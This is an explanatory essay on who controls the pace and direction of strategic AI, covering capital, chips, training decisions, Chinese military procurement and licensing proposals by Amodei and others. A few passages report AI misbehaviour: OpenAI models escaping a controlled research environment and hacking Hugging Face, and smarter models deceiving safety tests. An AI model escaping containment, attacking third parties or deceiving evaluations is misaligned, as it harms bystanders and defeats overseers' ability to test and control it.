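# Public versus private control over the pace and direction of strategic AI development

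## What controlling the pace and direction of AI means, and who does it now

Strategic AI means AI systems whose capabilities affect military power, intelligence or the balance between states, whether or not anyone built them for that purpose. Private companies build most of it. A few American firms (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and several Chinese ones build frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached, and sell them mainly to businesses and the public. Armed forces then adapt these models. DefenseScoop, a military technology trade publication, describes the US defence department (the Pentagon) as hurrying to fit commercial models into battle management, threat detection and supply logistics.

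Companies therefore make decisions that governments made in earlier arms programmes, and people disagree sharply about whether they should. Some would leave the decisions with the firms, some want an authority that can halt a project, and others want the government to run the leading programme itself. These positions are hard to compare without specifying whether the control is over the pace of development, the pace of release, or direction. The pace of development is how fast the capabilities of the leading models advance, and the pace of release is how fast developers make those models available to customers. Direction means which capabilities developers build and which uses they permit. A government can control one of these without controlling the others. For example, a ministry that forbids its forces to let software choose targets has set direction but not pace.

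### Slowing development and slowing release

People often treat the first two as the same thing. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an essay arguing that the frontier should advance slowly enough for safety work to keep up. A column in Observer welcomed the essay but gave "pacing" a narrower meaning, in which investment and research continue at full speed and restraint comes when a finished model is ready for the market. The columnist compared this to medicine, where a drug company may work with dangerous compounds in its laboratory but has to test a drug for safety before pharmacies can stock it.

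Checking models at the point of release is a coherent position, and it puts a fairly light burden on developers, since nobody has to stop building. It helps prevent harms that depend on customer access, such as a criminal using a model to write malware. It does much less about harms that begin inside the company, because these can happen before release. A foreign intelligence service can steal an unreleased model, and a developer can use one to work on its successor. When AI does more and more of that work at each step, the process is called recursive self-improvement. In the November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accordingly asks for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, though he still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists among his proposals compulsory risk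 assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses one internally.

Withholding a strategic AI model from the public may not slow its military use, because an intelligence agency could still get it. It could even give one state a period of exclusive access. A rival government looking for signs of restraint would therefore learn little from a delayed product launch and would have to look at training instead.

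### Who holds the levers

Six levers bear on pace, release and direction. The table shows who holds each in the United States as of December 2026.

| Lever | What it chiefly sets | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Pace of development | Technology companies, their shareholders and, increasingly, their lenders |
| Chips | Pace of development | Companies at home; the federal government for exports |
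| Starting a training run | Pace of development, and which capabilities emerge | The developer |
| Release | Pace of release | The developer |
| Contract terms | Direction, for one customer's uses | The developer and the customer, by negotiation |
| Law | Any of the three | Congress and the states, which have used it sparingly |

The decision to start a training run is the most direct control on the pace of AI development, and a recent case shows a private company exercising it. Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next frontier model in November but moved the start to January, a delay of at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data.) InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) gives the reasons as better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that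 make up a trained model, and better alignment, meaning closer agreement between the model's behaviour and what its makers intend. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that no security incident lay behind the delay. Anthropic chose to wait and for how long, it can change its mind, and its competitors have no obligation to delay their own training in return.

The same report shows that Anthropic will do less alone than it would like the law to require of every firm. It plans to try waiting 14 days between finishing an advanced model and using it in research on later ones, while Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

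The US government already controls access to advanced chips, but it uses that control abroad. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), American rules forbid selling or directly shipping the most advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies can still use the same computing power remotely. Amodei wants that gap closed too. No equivalent rule limits how much compute (the computing power used to train or run models) an American developer may buy for itself.

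Contract terms affect the direction of AI but not its pace, since they don't change when the next model is released. A developer's usage policy prohibits certain uses of its model, and a government customer may want those limits removed. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over such limits.

Law could cover every lever in the table, but for now it covers few. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require them to get a licence that the state could refuse. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that legislation in Washington has largely stalled, with Republicans following President Trump in dismissing calls for regulation. Democrats take over both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and may pass something, though they would still need to get it past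 the White House.

### The money

The four largest American spenders, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, began 2026 planning more than $640 billion in capital spending for the year. A Financial Times tally after first-quarter earnings put the total at about $725 billion. The analyst Fitzgerald's (2026) running count in *Follow the CAPEX* put it at $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion at the end of October, after Meta raised the bottom of its range and Microsoft trimmed its plan. Most of the money is going to AI, according to New York Times reporting relayed by IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026), and the total is roughly three times what the four spent two years earlier.

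By comparison, the Pentagon has asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure in its budget for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, describes the sum as a multi-year investment, so comparing it with a single year of corporate spending makes the government's spending look relatively larger than it is. The four companies spent over $210 billion between July and September, and at that rate they would spend $46 billion in about twenty days.

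The Pentagon also does not have the money yet. The trade publication MeriTalk places the $46 billion inside a separate $350 billion package that the administration hoped to pass by reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a package of that size is "not going to happen", as Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) reported on 19 November. Senate appropriators have proposed moving nearly $69 billion of the package into the ordinary budget, which MeriTalk says would benefit missile defence, autonomous systems and munitions. DefenseScoop reports a $29.5 billion plan for fiscal 2027, called "AI Arsenal", to buy supercomputers and secure data centres. It is unclear how this plan relates to the $46 billion, so the two figures cannot be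 added together.

The comparison shows who is paying for the next generation of data centres, and so who initially decides how large they will be. The government could still compete if it gave up other things, since the administration's whole defence request, about $1.45 trillion, is roughly twice the four firms' capital spending. Spending is also a poor guide to legal authority, because governments license airliners and nuclear reactors that they never paid for. If the Pentagon did get its computers, it could run models (mostly other people's) without depending on a cloud company, but it would gain no say over when Google trains its next model.

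The corporate total is an imperfect measure of frontier development. It includes capacity that the four companies rent to customers or use for search and advertising, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which build frontier models, are not among the four.

Lenders and shareholders have more influence over the pace of AI development than they used to. A Reuters analysis, carried in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026), found that the four companies and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026 but generated only $542.9 billion in cash from their operations. That was the first such shortfall since 2011. The same five companies issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in that period, according to LaC News24. If bond buyers became less willing to lend, AI development might slow more abruptly than under any bill Congress is likely to pass,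 even though nobody had chosen to slow it for reasons of safety or strategy.

### Why the state does not lead this time

Governments led the development of most strategic technologies in the twentieth century because they were the only or first customers. The US Army directed the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and the government owned the plants that contractors ran. The military paid for ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and for the GPS satellites. Missile and space programmes bought early integrated circuits at prices that commercial buyers would not have paid. A government that pays for an entire programme can set its timetable, choose its goals and classify its results.

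Public money also supported frontier AI, through decades of university research. But by the time developers needed very large, expensive training runs, there was already a commercial market to pay for them. The chips descended from graphics processors for video games, cloud companies already owned data centres, and the engineers worked at the companies. The technology is also more general than a warhead. A model that finds faults in a bank's software can find them in an enemy's, so ordinary customers finance a military capability without anyone having ordered it.

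### From ordinary law to a central project

The possible arrangements range from almost wholly private to wholly public. Under ordinary law only, a developer follows the same rules on liability, fraud and exports as any other company. Voluntary commitments, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, add public promises that the firm can later withdraw. Licensing requires a developer to get a permit, which an official may refuse, before it trains or releases a model above some threshold. Under contract control, the government sets terms as a buyer. Part ownership gives the government shares and perhaps a seat on the board. The US government took a stake of about a tenth in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, a recent precedent in a related industry. A central project, the most public arrangement, is a single government-directed programme that replaces or absorbs the competing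 private developers.

This order reflects how closely the state is involved in the work, not how much it can slow the work down. For example, a licensing authority could stop a training run, while a minority shareholder usually couldn't and a customer can only decline to buy. The United States today combines ordinary law with voluntary commitments, plus contract control where the government is the customer.

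*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares two arrangements near the ends of this range. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards extinction as a likely result of present trends and favours an internationally agreed halt. The paper rates its "Light-Touch" scenario, which is close to present American practice, as high risk for misuse and medium risk for war. It rates its "US National Project" scenario as low risk for misuse, because fewer people can get hold of the models, but high risk for war and lasting authoritarian rule. Both scenarios are rated high risk for loss of control over the AI itself. The ratings are only two researchers' judgements, but they suggest that a state racing other states may have as little reason to slow down as a company racing other companies, which arguments over ownership tend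 to overlook.

### China

China mixes public and private control, though it is often placed at the public end of the range. Private companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba build leading models, as do state institutes and universities. The Communist Party sets priorities through national plans, and state-backed funds hold "golden shares" in units of some large internet companies, which are small stakes that carry rights well beyond their size. The state also has legal power over the release of models that the US government lacks. As the Observer column notes, certain generative AI services must pass security assessments and file details of their algorithms, with much of the emphasis on content, social stability and compliance with the state. These rules govern what reaches the public. It is harder to tell from outside how far the party decides when a private laboratory starts its next training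 run, and American chip controls also constrain that decision.

Military purchasing is better documented. Beijing's policy of military-civil fusion aims to draw civilian technology into the armed forces and to make the old state arms manufacturers compete. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws on 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published between January 2023 and December 2024. The notices named 1,560 winning organisations. Of the 338 that won at least twice, the report classifies 243 as "nontraditional vendors", companies that do not report any state ownership. Those companies won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned enterprises or the research institutions.

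State-owned enterprises won $242.9 million in contracts, against $100.8 million for nontraditional vendors, and their average contract was worth more than four times as much. Eleven of the fifteen most successful suppliers were state-owned enterprises or research bodies tied to the defence sector, led by China Electronics Technology Group Corporation with 90 contracts. Only one nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won at least 20. Purchasing also grew, from 1,039 PLA notices in May to December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. The study reports this as a 16 percent rise, but its counts give about 20 percent.

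The evidence shows that the PLA buys widely from civilian firms in small amounts, but little more. The study leaves out classified purchases, and the notices that gave a price add up to only $535.5 million over two years, compared with a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. The study counts drones, logistics systems and virtual reality as "AI-related", along with language models. McFaul and his co-authors also accept that many of the vendors almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state. Their figures show who supplies the army, which concerns the direction of AI, but not who sets the pace at China's frontier laboratories.

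### Europe and Britain

The European Union relies on law. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations). The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand that a company restrict such a model on the European market or withdraw it, but the Act does not require a licence to train one. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which leaves the most obviously strategic uses to the member states. Britain relies more on access. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models, some of them before release, by agreement with the developers, but it has no licensing power. Neither the EU nor Britain has much control over capital or training decisions. Europe's best-known developer,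 the French company Mistral, works on a far smaller scale than the American leaders, and Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to the American company Alphabet.

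## The case for leaving the pace to firms

Many people in Washington think American developers should keep deciding when to train and release their models, under ordinary law and without special permission. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the general argument in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar and now co-chair of his science and technology council, has attacked successive proposals for legislation on frontier AI. Trump argues that failing to be first is the greater danger.

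These three want different things. Trump opposes any slowdown. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) reports that he answered the September calls for restraint with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Sacks objects only to the government imposing a slowdown. When Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the frontier should advance more slowly, he told them to "go ahead" in a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He wrote that if their unreleased models were frightening enough, they should slow down without waiting for Washington. Thierer's main concern is ownership. He opposes Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the government own half of each large AI company, and the equity stakes that Trump officials have reportedly discussed with developers. He would accept broad taxes or regulations that apply generally.

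The administration has not always left release decisions to the firms either. In June it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Thierer objected to the suspension too, as the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026) reports, although he has little sympathy for Anthropic's views on regulation.

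### What firms know

Thierer treats markets as a way to find out which designs work and what people will pay for. Nobody knows this in advance, so many firms try different things, and the attempts that fail lose money and end. If the government co-owned AI systems, officials would have to decide which firms to support and which technical solutions to develop. They would know less than the engineers, and a wrong choice could hold back a whole industry instead of one company.

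This argument is good on direction and strong against a central project, but it is weaker on pace. How fast to go depends partly on how much risk outsiders should bear, and knowing how a model works doesn't settle that. A developer can learn from sales what its customers want, but little about harm to anyone else. Superior knowledge also has limits. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports that in July OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI knew more about those models than any official did, but it still failed to contain them.

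Sacks admits in his September post that he can't see what the developers see in their laboratories. An official without that information would struggle to choose a sensible pace, which supports Thierer's case. But the same official couldn't tell whether a company was right to call its model safe. That is a reason to require firms to disclose more, whoever sets the pace.

### Competition as a check

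Sacks says frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize". With several developers, none can dictate terms, and a customer who distrusts one model can buy another. He adds that unpredictable models already do worse in the market, so OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial reason to give up some raw power for reliability.

The strength of this protection depends on how many real competitors there are. In the same post, Sacks calls OpenAI and Anthropic a duopoly, which weakens his case for relying on competition to spread power. Later events suggest he overstated the two companies' dominance. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and claims the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei himself says that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Meta's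 open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026).

The rivalry is real, but the challengers are some of the richest companies in the world. Open models spread power further, though Amodei points out that people still need compute to run them. Competition best corrects mistakes that customers notice and can recover from. Hugging Face was a bystander in July, and it could not have protected itself by switching suppliers.

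### Fixed costs and regulatory capture

A licence requires tests, audits and lawyers, and much of their cost is the same for a small company as for a large one. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take half the revenue of a start-up with $20 million in sales, but less than 0.02% of Anthropic's, which was running at about $65 billion a year in August. Large firms might welcome a licensing system because it kept smaller ones out. Liability, by contrast, grows with what a product does, as the Townhall article on capture points out.

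Regulatory capture means that an agency comes to serve the firms it regulates rather than the public. In an October 2025 post, Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing it (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). In August 2026 he called the company's proposals a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in line for approval. Americans for Prosperity's *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI* had already made the same case after a Senate hearing in 2023, with OpenAI as the likely beneficiary.

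Townhall's historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new trunk airline in 40 years. Kahn replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even with food safety rules. The airline case supports both arguments. The board protected incumbents by controlling routes and fares. After Congress began to remove those controls in 1978, new airlines entered the market, even though they still needed a safety certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration. Nuclear power is a harder example for supporters of licensing. American utilities ordered almost no reactors for about three decades after the late 1970s. Changing safety rules were one cause, along with weak demand and high construction costs.

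A rule's effects are a better test of regulatory capture than its backers' motives. Sacks himself conceded in March that Anthropic might be acting from ideology, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), and a sincere company can still write a rule that suits it. The relevant questions are whether the rule burdens small rivals that pose little of the danger it targets, displaces stricter rules, or lets firms choose their own inspectors. Some evidence would take a few years to appear, such as whether the agency had ever refused a large incumbent and whether it was approving newcomers.

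The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October offers mixed support for Sacks's argument. The company wrote the text, developers could pay their own evaluators, and the bill would override some state laws. Anthropic also spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). But the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, a threshold that Mother Jones attacks as far too high. Sacks fears that an agency would be hard on small firms, and Mother Jones worries about leniency toward large ones. Either would be a form of capture, but officials could block models so rarely that the long queues Sacks predicts are unlikely.

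### A rule for the largest developers only

Sacks has come close to accepting a narrower law. On 17 October he wrote that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He objects to the draft's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the same figure as in the EU's AI Act. Leading models now take about a hundred times as much, 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). In a post quoted by OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, Sacks also infers from the draft that a start-up adapting an open model of 10^25 FLOP would "presumably" be subject to all the bill's rules.

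A fixed compute threshold would also cover more companies every year as compute gets cheaper. Congress could fix these problems by setting a higher threshold, raising it over time and exempting firms with little revenue. Amodei says many of the rules he has supported contained such exemptions. A company that can pay for a training run of 10^27 FLOP can also pay an auditor, so the objection about fixed costs mostly doesn't apply to a rule limited to such companies.

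Rules aimed only at frontier developers are still open to the complaint about influence. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that they let incumbents write the rules and then keep competitors out. An agency that regulated only a handful of firms would depend on them for information and probably for recruits. Sacks makes a related charge against METR, a non-profit that tests models and that Amodei has named as a suitable outside evaluator, calling it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". If he is right, METR has a conflict of interest. That would be a good reason to choose evaluators some other way, but it isn't evidence that METR has softened a finding.

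### China and the use of a lead

The argument from competition with China has the most political force. It runs as follows:

1. The country with the best AI will gain a large military and economic advantage.
2. American limits would bind only companies within American reach.
3. China would not adopt the same limits.
4. America's lead is small, so delay at home could hand it to China.

Sacks concludes in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) that "China's gonna win if we do this".

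Amodei accepts much of this. In an interview with ChinaTalk he called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down "absolutely correct". He proposed widening the lead with export controls and then using part of it for safety. If America were two years ahead, he suggested, it could perhaps use six months, a quarter of the lead, to make its own systems safe. In November, however, he put the lead at rarely more than six to 12 months, so taking six months would use up half to all of it.

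America's lead doesn't depend only on how fast its firms work. According to Brookings, Chinese developers are short of compute, partly because of American chip controls and partly because they have less capital. Someone who accepts all four steps could therefore ask for tighter export controls and still support limits at home. The four steps also don't show that private companies should be in charge, since a government that cared only about being first might run a crash programme. That conclusion needs a further premise, which Stephen Moore supplies in Creators Syndicate's *For America to Win the AI Race, Keep Government's Hands Off*. He argues that private enterprise is far superior to China's central control. Kahn notes that China already has stricter rules than America on labelling AI-generated content. This shows that a country can regulate and still compete, but labelling has little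 to do with pace.

Whether a lead allows time for safety depends on who can use it. Several American companies share the lead over China, and each has a domestic rival close behind. Anthropic could be a year ahead of every Chinese developer and still lose customers to Google if it paused for three months. Its delay of at least six weeks shows that a firm will sometimes give up part of its lead for safety, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the July attack. Google released its four models during the same autumn.

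Long-term contracts also give firms a reason to move quickly. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable, according to an opinion article in Common Dreams. The article also quotes Trump explaining, after his September summit with Xi Jinping, why he refused to cooperate on AI beyond a channel for reporting incidents: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." On this evidence, firms have used weeks of their lead for safety and most of the rest to go faster.

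This part of the argument is also hard to reconcile with Sacks's "go ahead". If a delay required by law would help China, so would a voluntary delay of the same length. Sacks could answer that a company can end its own pause at any time, while he says the agencies that approve aircraft and medicines take years. That is a fair objection to an open-ended approval process, but a weaker one to Amodei's proposed fixed wait of 60 to 90 days, even though he would let an agency extend it.

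### Whether liability is enough

Sacks and Thierer rely on ordinary law to restrain careless developers. In testimony to Congress, Thierer stressed that existing laws, including those on data security, already apply to AI. Sacks says that OpenAI and Anthropic face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a truly damaging cyberattack. A company that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to test more and, if necessary, to wait. No official has to choose its timetable. The EU's strict product-liability rules start on 9 December 2026, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). They will increase the pressure on developers because a victim will have to prove a defect and the harm it caused, but not that the maker was negligent.

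Liability works less well as the possible harm grows, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer runs a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected cost to society is $10 billion. If the company is worth $2 trillion, roughly the valuation reported for Anthropic's share offering, its shareholders can lose no more than that, so their expected loss is only $2 billion. They have reason to spend up to $2 billion on prevention, although spending up to $10 billion would be worthwhile for society. The Common Dreams article argues more broadly that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume someone can pay for the harm afterwards. That assumption fails for a catastrophe that kills most of the people who would have sued.

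Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap for harms that an insurer could cover, but not for the largest ones. Liability is also a weak check on military uses, because foreign victims of an armed force can seldom sue it or its suppliers in American courts.

Sacks could reply that such disasters are too speculative to justify a new regulator. He calls loss of control a legitimate worry but says there is "simply no evidence" for the level of alarm. Ordinary liability covers most of what matters if he is right about the probabilities, but courts will act too late to prevent the harm if he is wrong.

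He also complains that Amodei wants an approval process that "supersedes product liability". But according to InfoCom, the new safety rules in the November proposal would add to existing liability, and companies that complied with all of them could still face claims.

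## The case for a legal power to license and halt private development

Liability pays for damage after it happens. People who think that is too late for frontier AI would let firms keep building, but want a public authority that can test, delay or stop a model beforehand. Amodei has set out the most detailed recent version of this proposal. On 30 November he followed his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), with five principles for legislation.

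He wants a law because even if Anthropic and most of its rivals behaved perfectly, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public, as Stanton quotes him. Voluntary promises don't solve this, because the most reckless firm is also the least likely to make or keep them.

A licence makes a developer wait for permission, while a power to halt lets it proceed until an official orders it to stop. The difference matters most when the agency is slow or short of staff, because its delays then hold up only the projects that need a licence. Amodei mostly asks for a power to halt, backed by compulsory tests, although his fifth principle comes close to a licence.

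### Assessments, tests and inspectors

Amodei's first principle is a duty to assess risk. He says Anthropic has long supported such a duty for models on sale, and he now wants it to apply each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. The company would examine the model's alignment and its own monitoring and security, publicly report serious incidents, and give sensitive details to evaluators or regulators. The duty alone wouldn't stop a company from training or using a model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, supports it but suspects a determined company could game any such rule. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps another for its real decisions.

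The second principle, compulsory testing, would give the government its main blocking power. Government agencies, or private bodies they license, would test frontier models for biological and cybersecurity dangers, loss of control and other threats to national security. If a model presented "an unacceptable risk to the public", the government could block its release, its use inside the company or its training run. Amodei wants these decisions to follow a defined administrative process so that they aren't arbitrary or secret. He doesn't define "unacceptable", so Congress or the agency would have to.

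Third, every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with much the same access as employees. They would judge whether the company's precautions are adequate and work as described. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* compares this to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. The government could decide to block a model based on the evaluators' findings.

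How well these duties work depends on the evaluators' access and the quality of their tests. Mowshowitz says the companies that already let evaluators in give them less access than an employee would get, partly to protect trade secrets. A statute could fix that by naming the records an evaluator may see and penalising companies that refuse to share them, which a voluntary arrangement can't do.

### The waiting period

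The fourth principle is to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Developers have used AI for years to write code and filter data, and Amodei has no objection to that. He wants to prevent the extreme case, in which models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. He proposes that when a company trains a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", it should not use that model to improve later ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

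Suppose a company finishes such a model on 1 March 2027. Under current rules, it could start using the model to develop a successor the same day. Under a 90-day rule, it would have to wait until 30 May, and its researchers would use the older model until then. They could still study the new model's safety, and the company could sell it if nobody had blocked its release.

Now suppose the successor would take six months to build with the older model's help and four with the new one's. Without the rule, the company would finish at the start of July. With the rule, it would do half the work at the slower rate by the end of May and the other half in two more months, finishing around the end of July. So the 90-day wait delays this successor by about 30 days, and a 60-day wait would delay it by about 20.

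The delay grows as AI does more of the work. If the new model could finish the whole job in one month instead of four, the same 90-day wait would delay completion by about 75 days. This is a good feature of the proposal, because the rule slows development only a little while AI is just a useful assistant, and much more when self-improvement is close to running by itself.

The effect over several generations of models is harder to estimate. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives projections from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the projected median delays are about two months for the full automation of AI research and about three and a half to five months for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The ranges around these medians are wide, and the projections generously assume that the rule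 starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's rule would cover only significantly more capable models, so a company might avoid it by making many small improvements, unless the agency measured the total gain since the last wait.

### Pacing by capability

Amodei's fifth principle is to regulate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. An agency would set capability thresholds, and a company could not train or deploy a model above one unless its safety and security had improved to match. According to Diario TI, he suggests the US government's existing AI testing centre for this role but gives no values for the thresholds.

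Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies may spend on AI research. Inspectors can check a cap by counting chips, but the same amount of compute produces a stronger model every year as methods improve. A capability threshold follows the danger more closely, but someone has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid contested judgements. He still wants the government to have the blocking power, because he trusts companies even less to weigh their own profits against risks to the public.

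### From aircraft certification to the laboratory

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed much weaker powers than he would seek by November, based on those of the Federal Aviation Administration. Outside testers would examine a model in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release, as it can ground an aircraft. Amodei said then that stronger measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble weapons-grade nuclear material more than aircraft. By November, he also wanted the government to have power over training and internal use.

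Anthropic published a framework for legislation alongside the June essay. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to report on risks at least every six months and tell the agency about serious security incidents within 15 days. The revenue and spending thresholds would exempt the start-ups that Sacks worries about. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue more generally for defining the regulated group by company instead of by model, because a system's abilities depend increasingly on the software around the model and the compute used to run it, which a training-compute threshold doesn't measure.

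The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would give the government less power than either essay would. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that an evaluator would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about a qualifying danger. The department would then have to take its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to halt the release. No other agency could order a halt.

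The table compares these proposals with two others.

| Proposal | What it could stop | Who would stop it | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June 2026 | Release | Government, after outside testing | Unacceptable risk in four named areas |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Release | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
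| Amodei, November 2026 | Release, internal use and training | Government | Unacceptable risk to the public, or capability that outruns safety |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | AI too capable relative to people | Companies, under standards they agree | No figure given |
| Casar and Sanders | Superintelligent AI | Criminal law | AI too powerful for humans to control |

### A ceiling instead of a gate

OpenAI published its proposal within hours of Amodei's. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that there should be "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", as quoted in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than humans. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

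In principle this is stricter than Amodei's fifth point. He would let capabilities rise as long as safety rose with them, whereas a limit relative to people would hold even after researchers had solved alignment. In practice it is much weaker. According to Diario TI, OpenAI relies on standards that companies agree among themselves and gives government no specific role. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is critical of both companies, points out that the post has no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body. OpenAI has suggested one possible yardstick, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Amodei welcomed it as a step towards a common measure of capability. Somebody would still have to work out how a model's ability to predict text relates to whether people can control it.

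A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, Common Dreams reports. Tom's Hardware says Sanders has proposed 20 years in prison for developing it, comparable to the penalty for illegally developing a nuclear weapon. One advantage of a ban is that companies can't bargain for approval one model at a time. But prosecutors would need to identify a superintelligent model, preferably before it exists, and a company could keep training stronger models while insisting that none were superintelligent. Enforcing a ban would therefore probably require the same testers and embedded evaluators that Amodei wants.

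Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argued in a 2023 essay for Brookings that conventional rule-making is too slow for AI. He proposed a specialised federal agency that would draw up standards with industry's help and then enforce them. This would suit thresholds that need revising every few months, but it would involve the regulated companies in the drafting, where critics of regulatory capture expect problems.

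### Whether officials can judge what they would be licensing

In *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026), published in the conservative Patriot Post, Geoffrey Douglas objects that officials almost certainly understand AI no better than the people who build it. He cites Amodei's own admissions in September that more intelligent models are better at deceiving tests and that developers "still only understand a tiny fraction" of what happens inside them. Regulators of aircraft and medicines have decades of evidence about what goes wrong. Douglas argues that an AI agency would have very little, yet could stop a company from building a model for its own use without showing that the model posed an imminent danger.

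Douglas is right that a test which a model can deceive is a poor basis for a licence. A pass might even do harm by giving customers unwarranted confidence. But the developer's own tests have the same weakness, so his objection is a reason to prefer rules that depend less on test results, not to leave the decision with the developer. The waiting period is one such rule, since an inspector mainly has to check dates and records of what the company used the model for. The fifth principle depends far more on judging safety, so the objection weakens it more.

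His complaint about imminent danger concerns who bears the burden of proof. An aircraft maker has to show that a new design is safe before an airline can fly passengers in it. The October draft instead puts the burden on the government, which would need to persuade a judge. Amodei's November principles shift some of it to the developer. If safety evidence is weak on both sides, whoever carries the burden will usually lose, so where it falls could matter more than the wording of any threshold.

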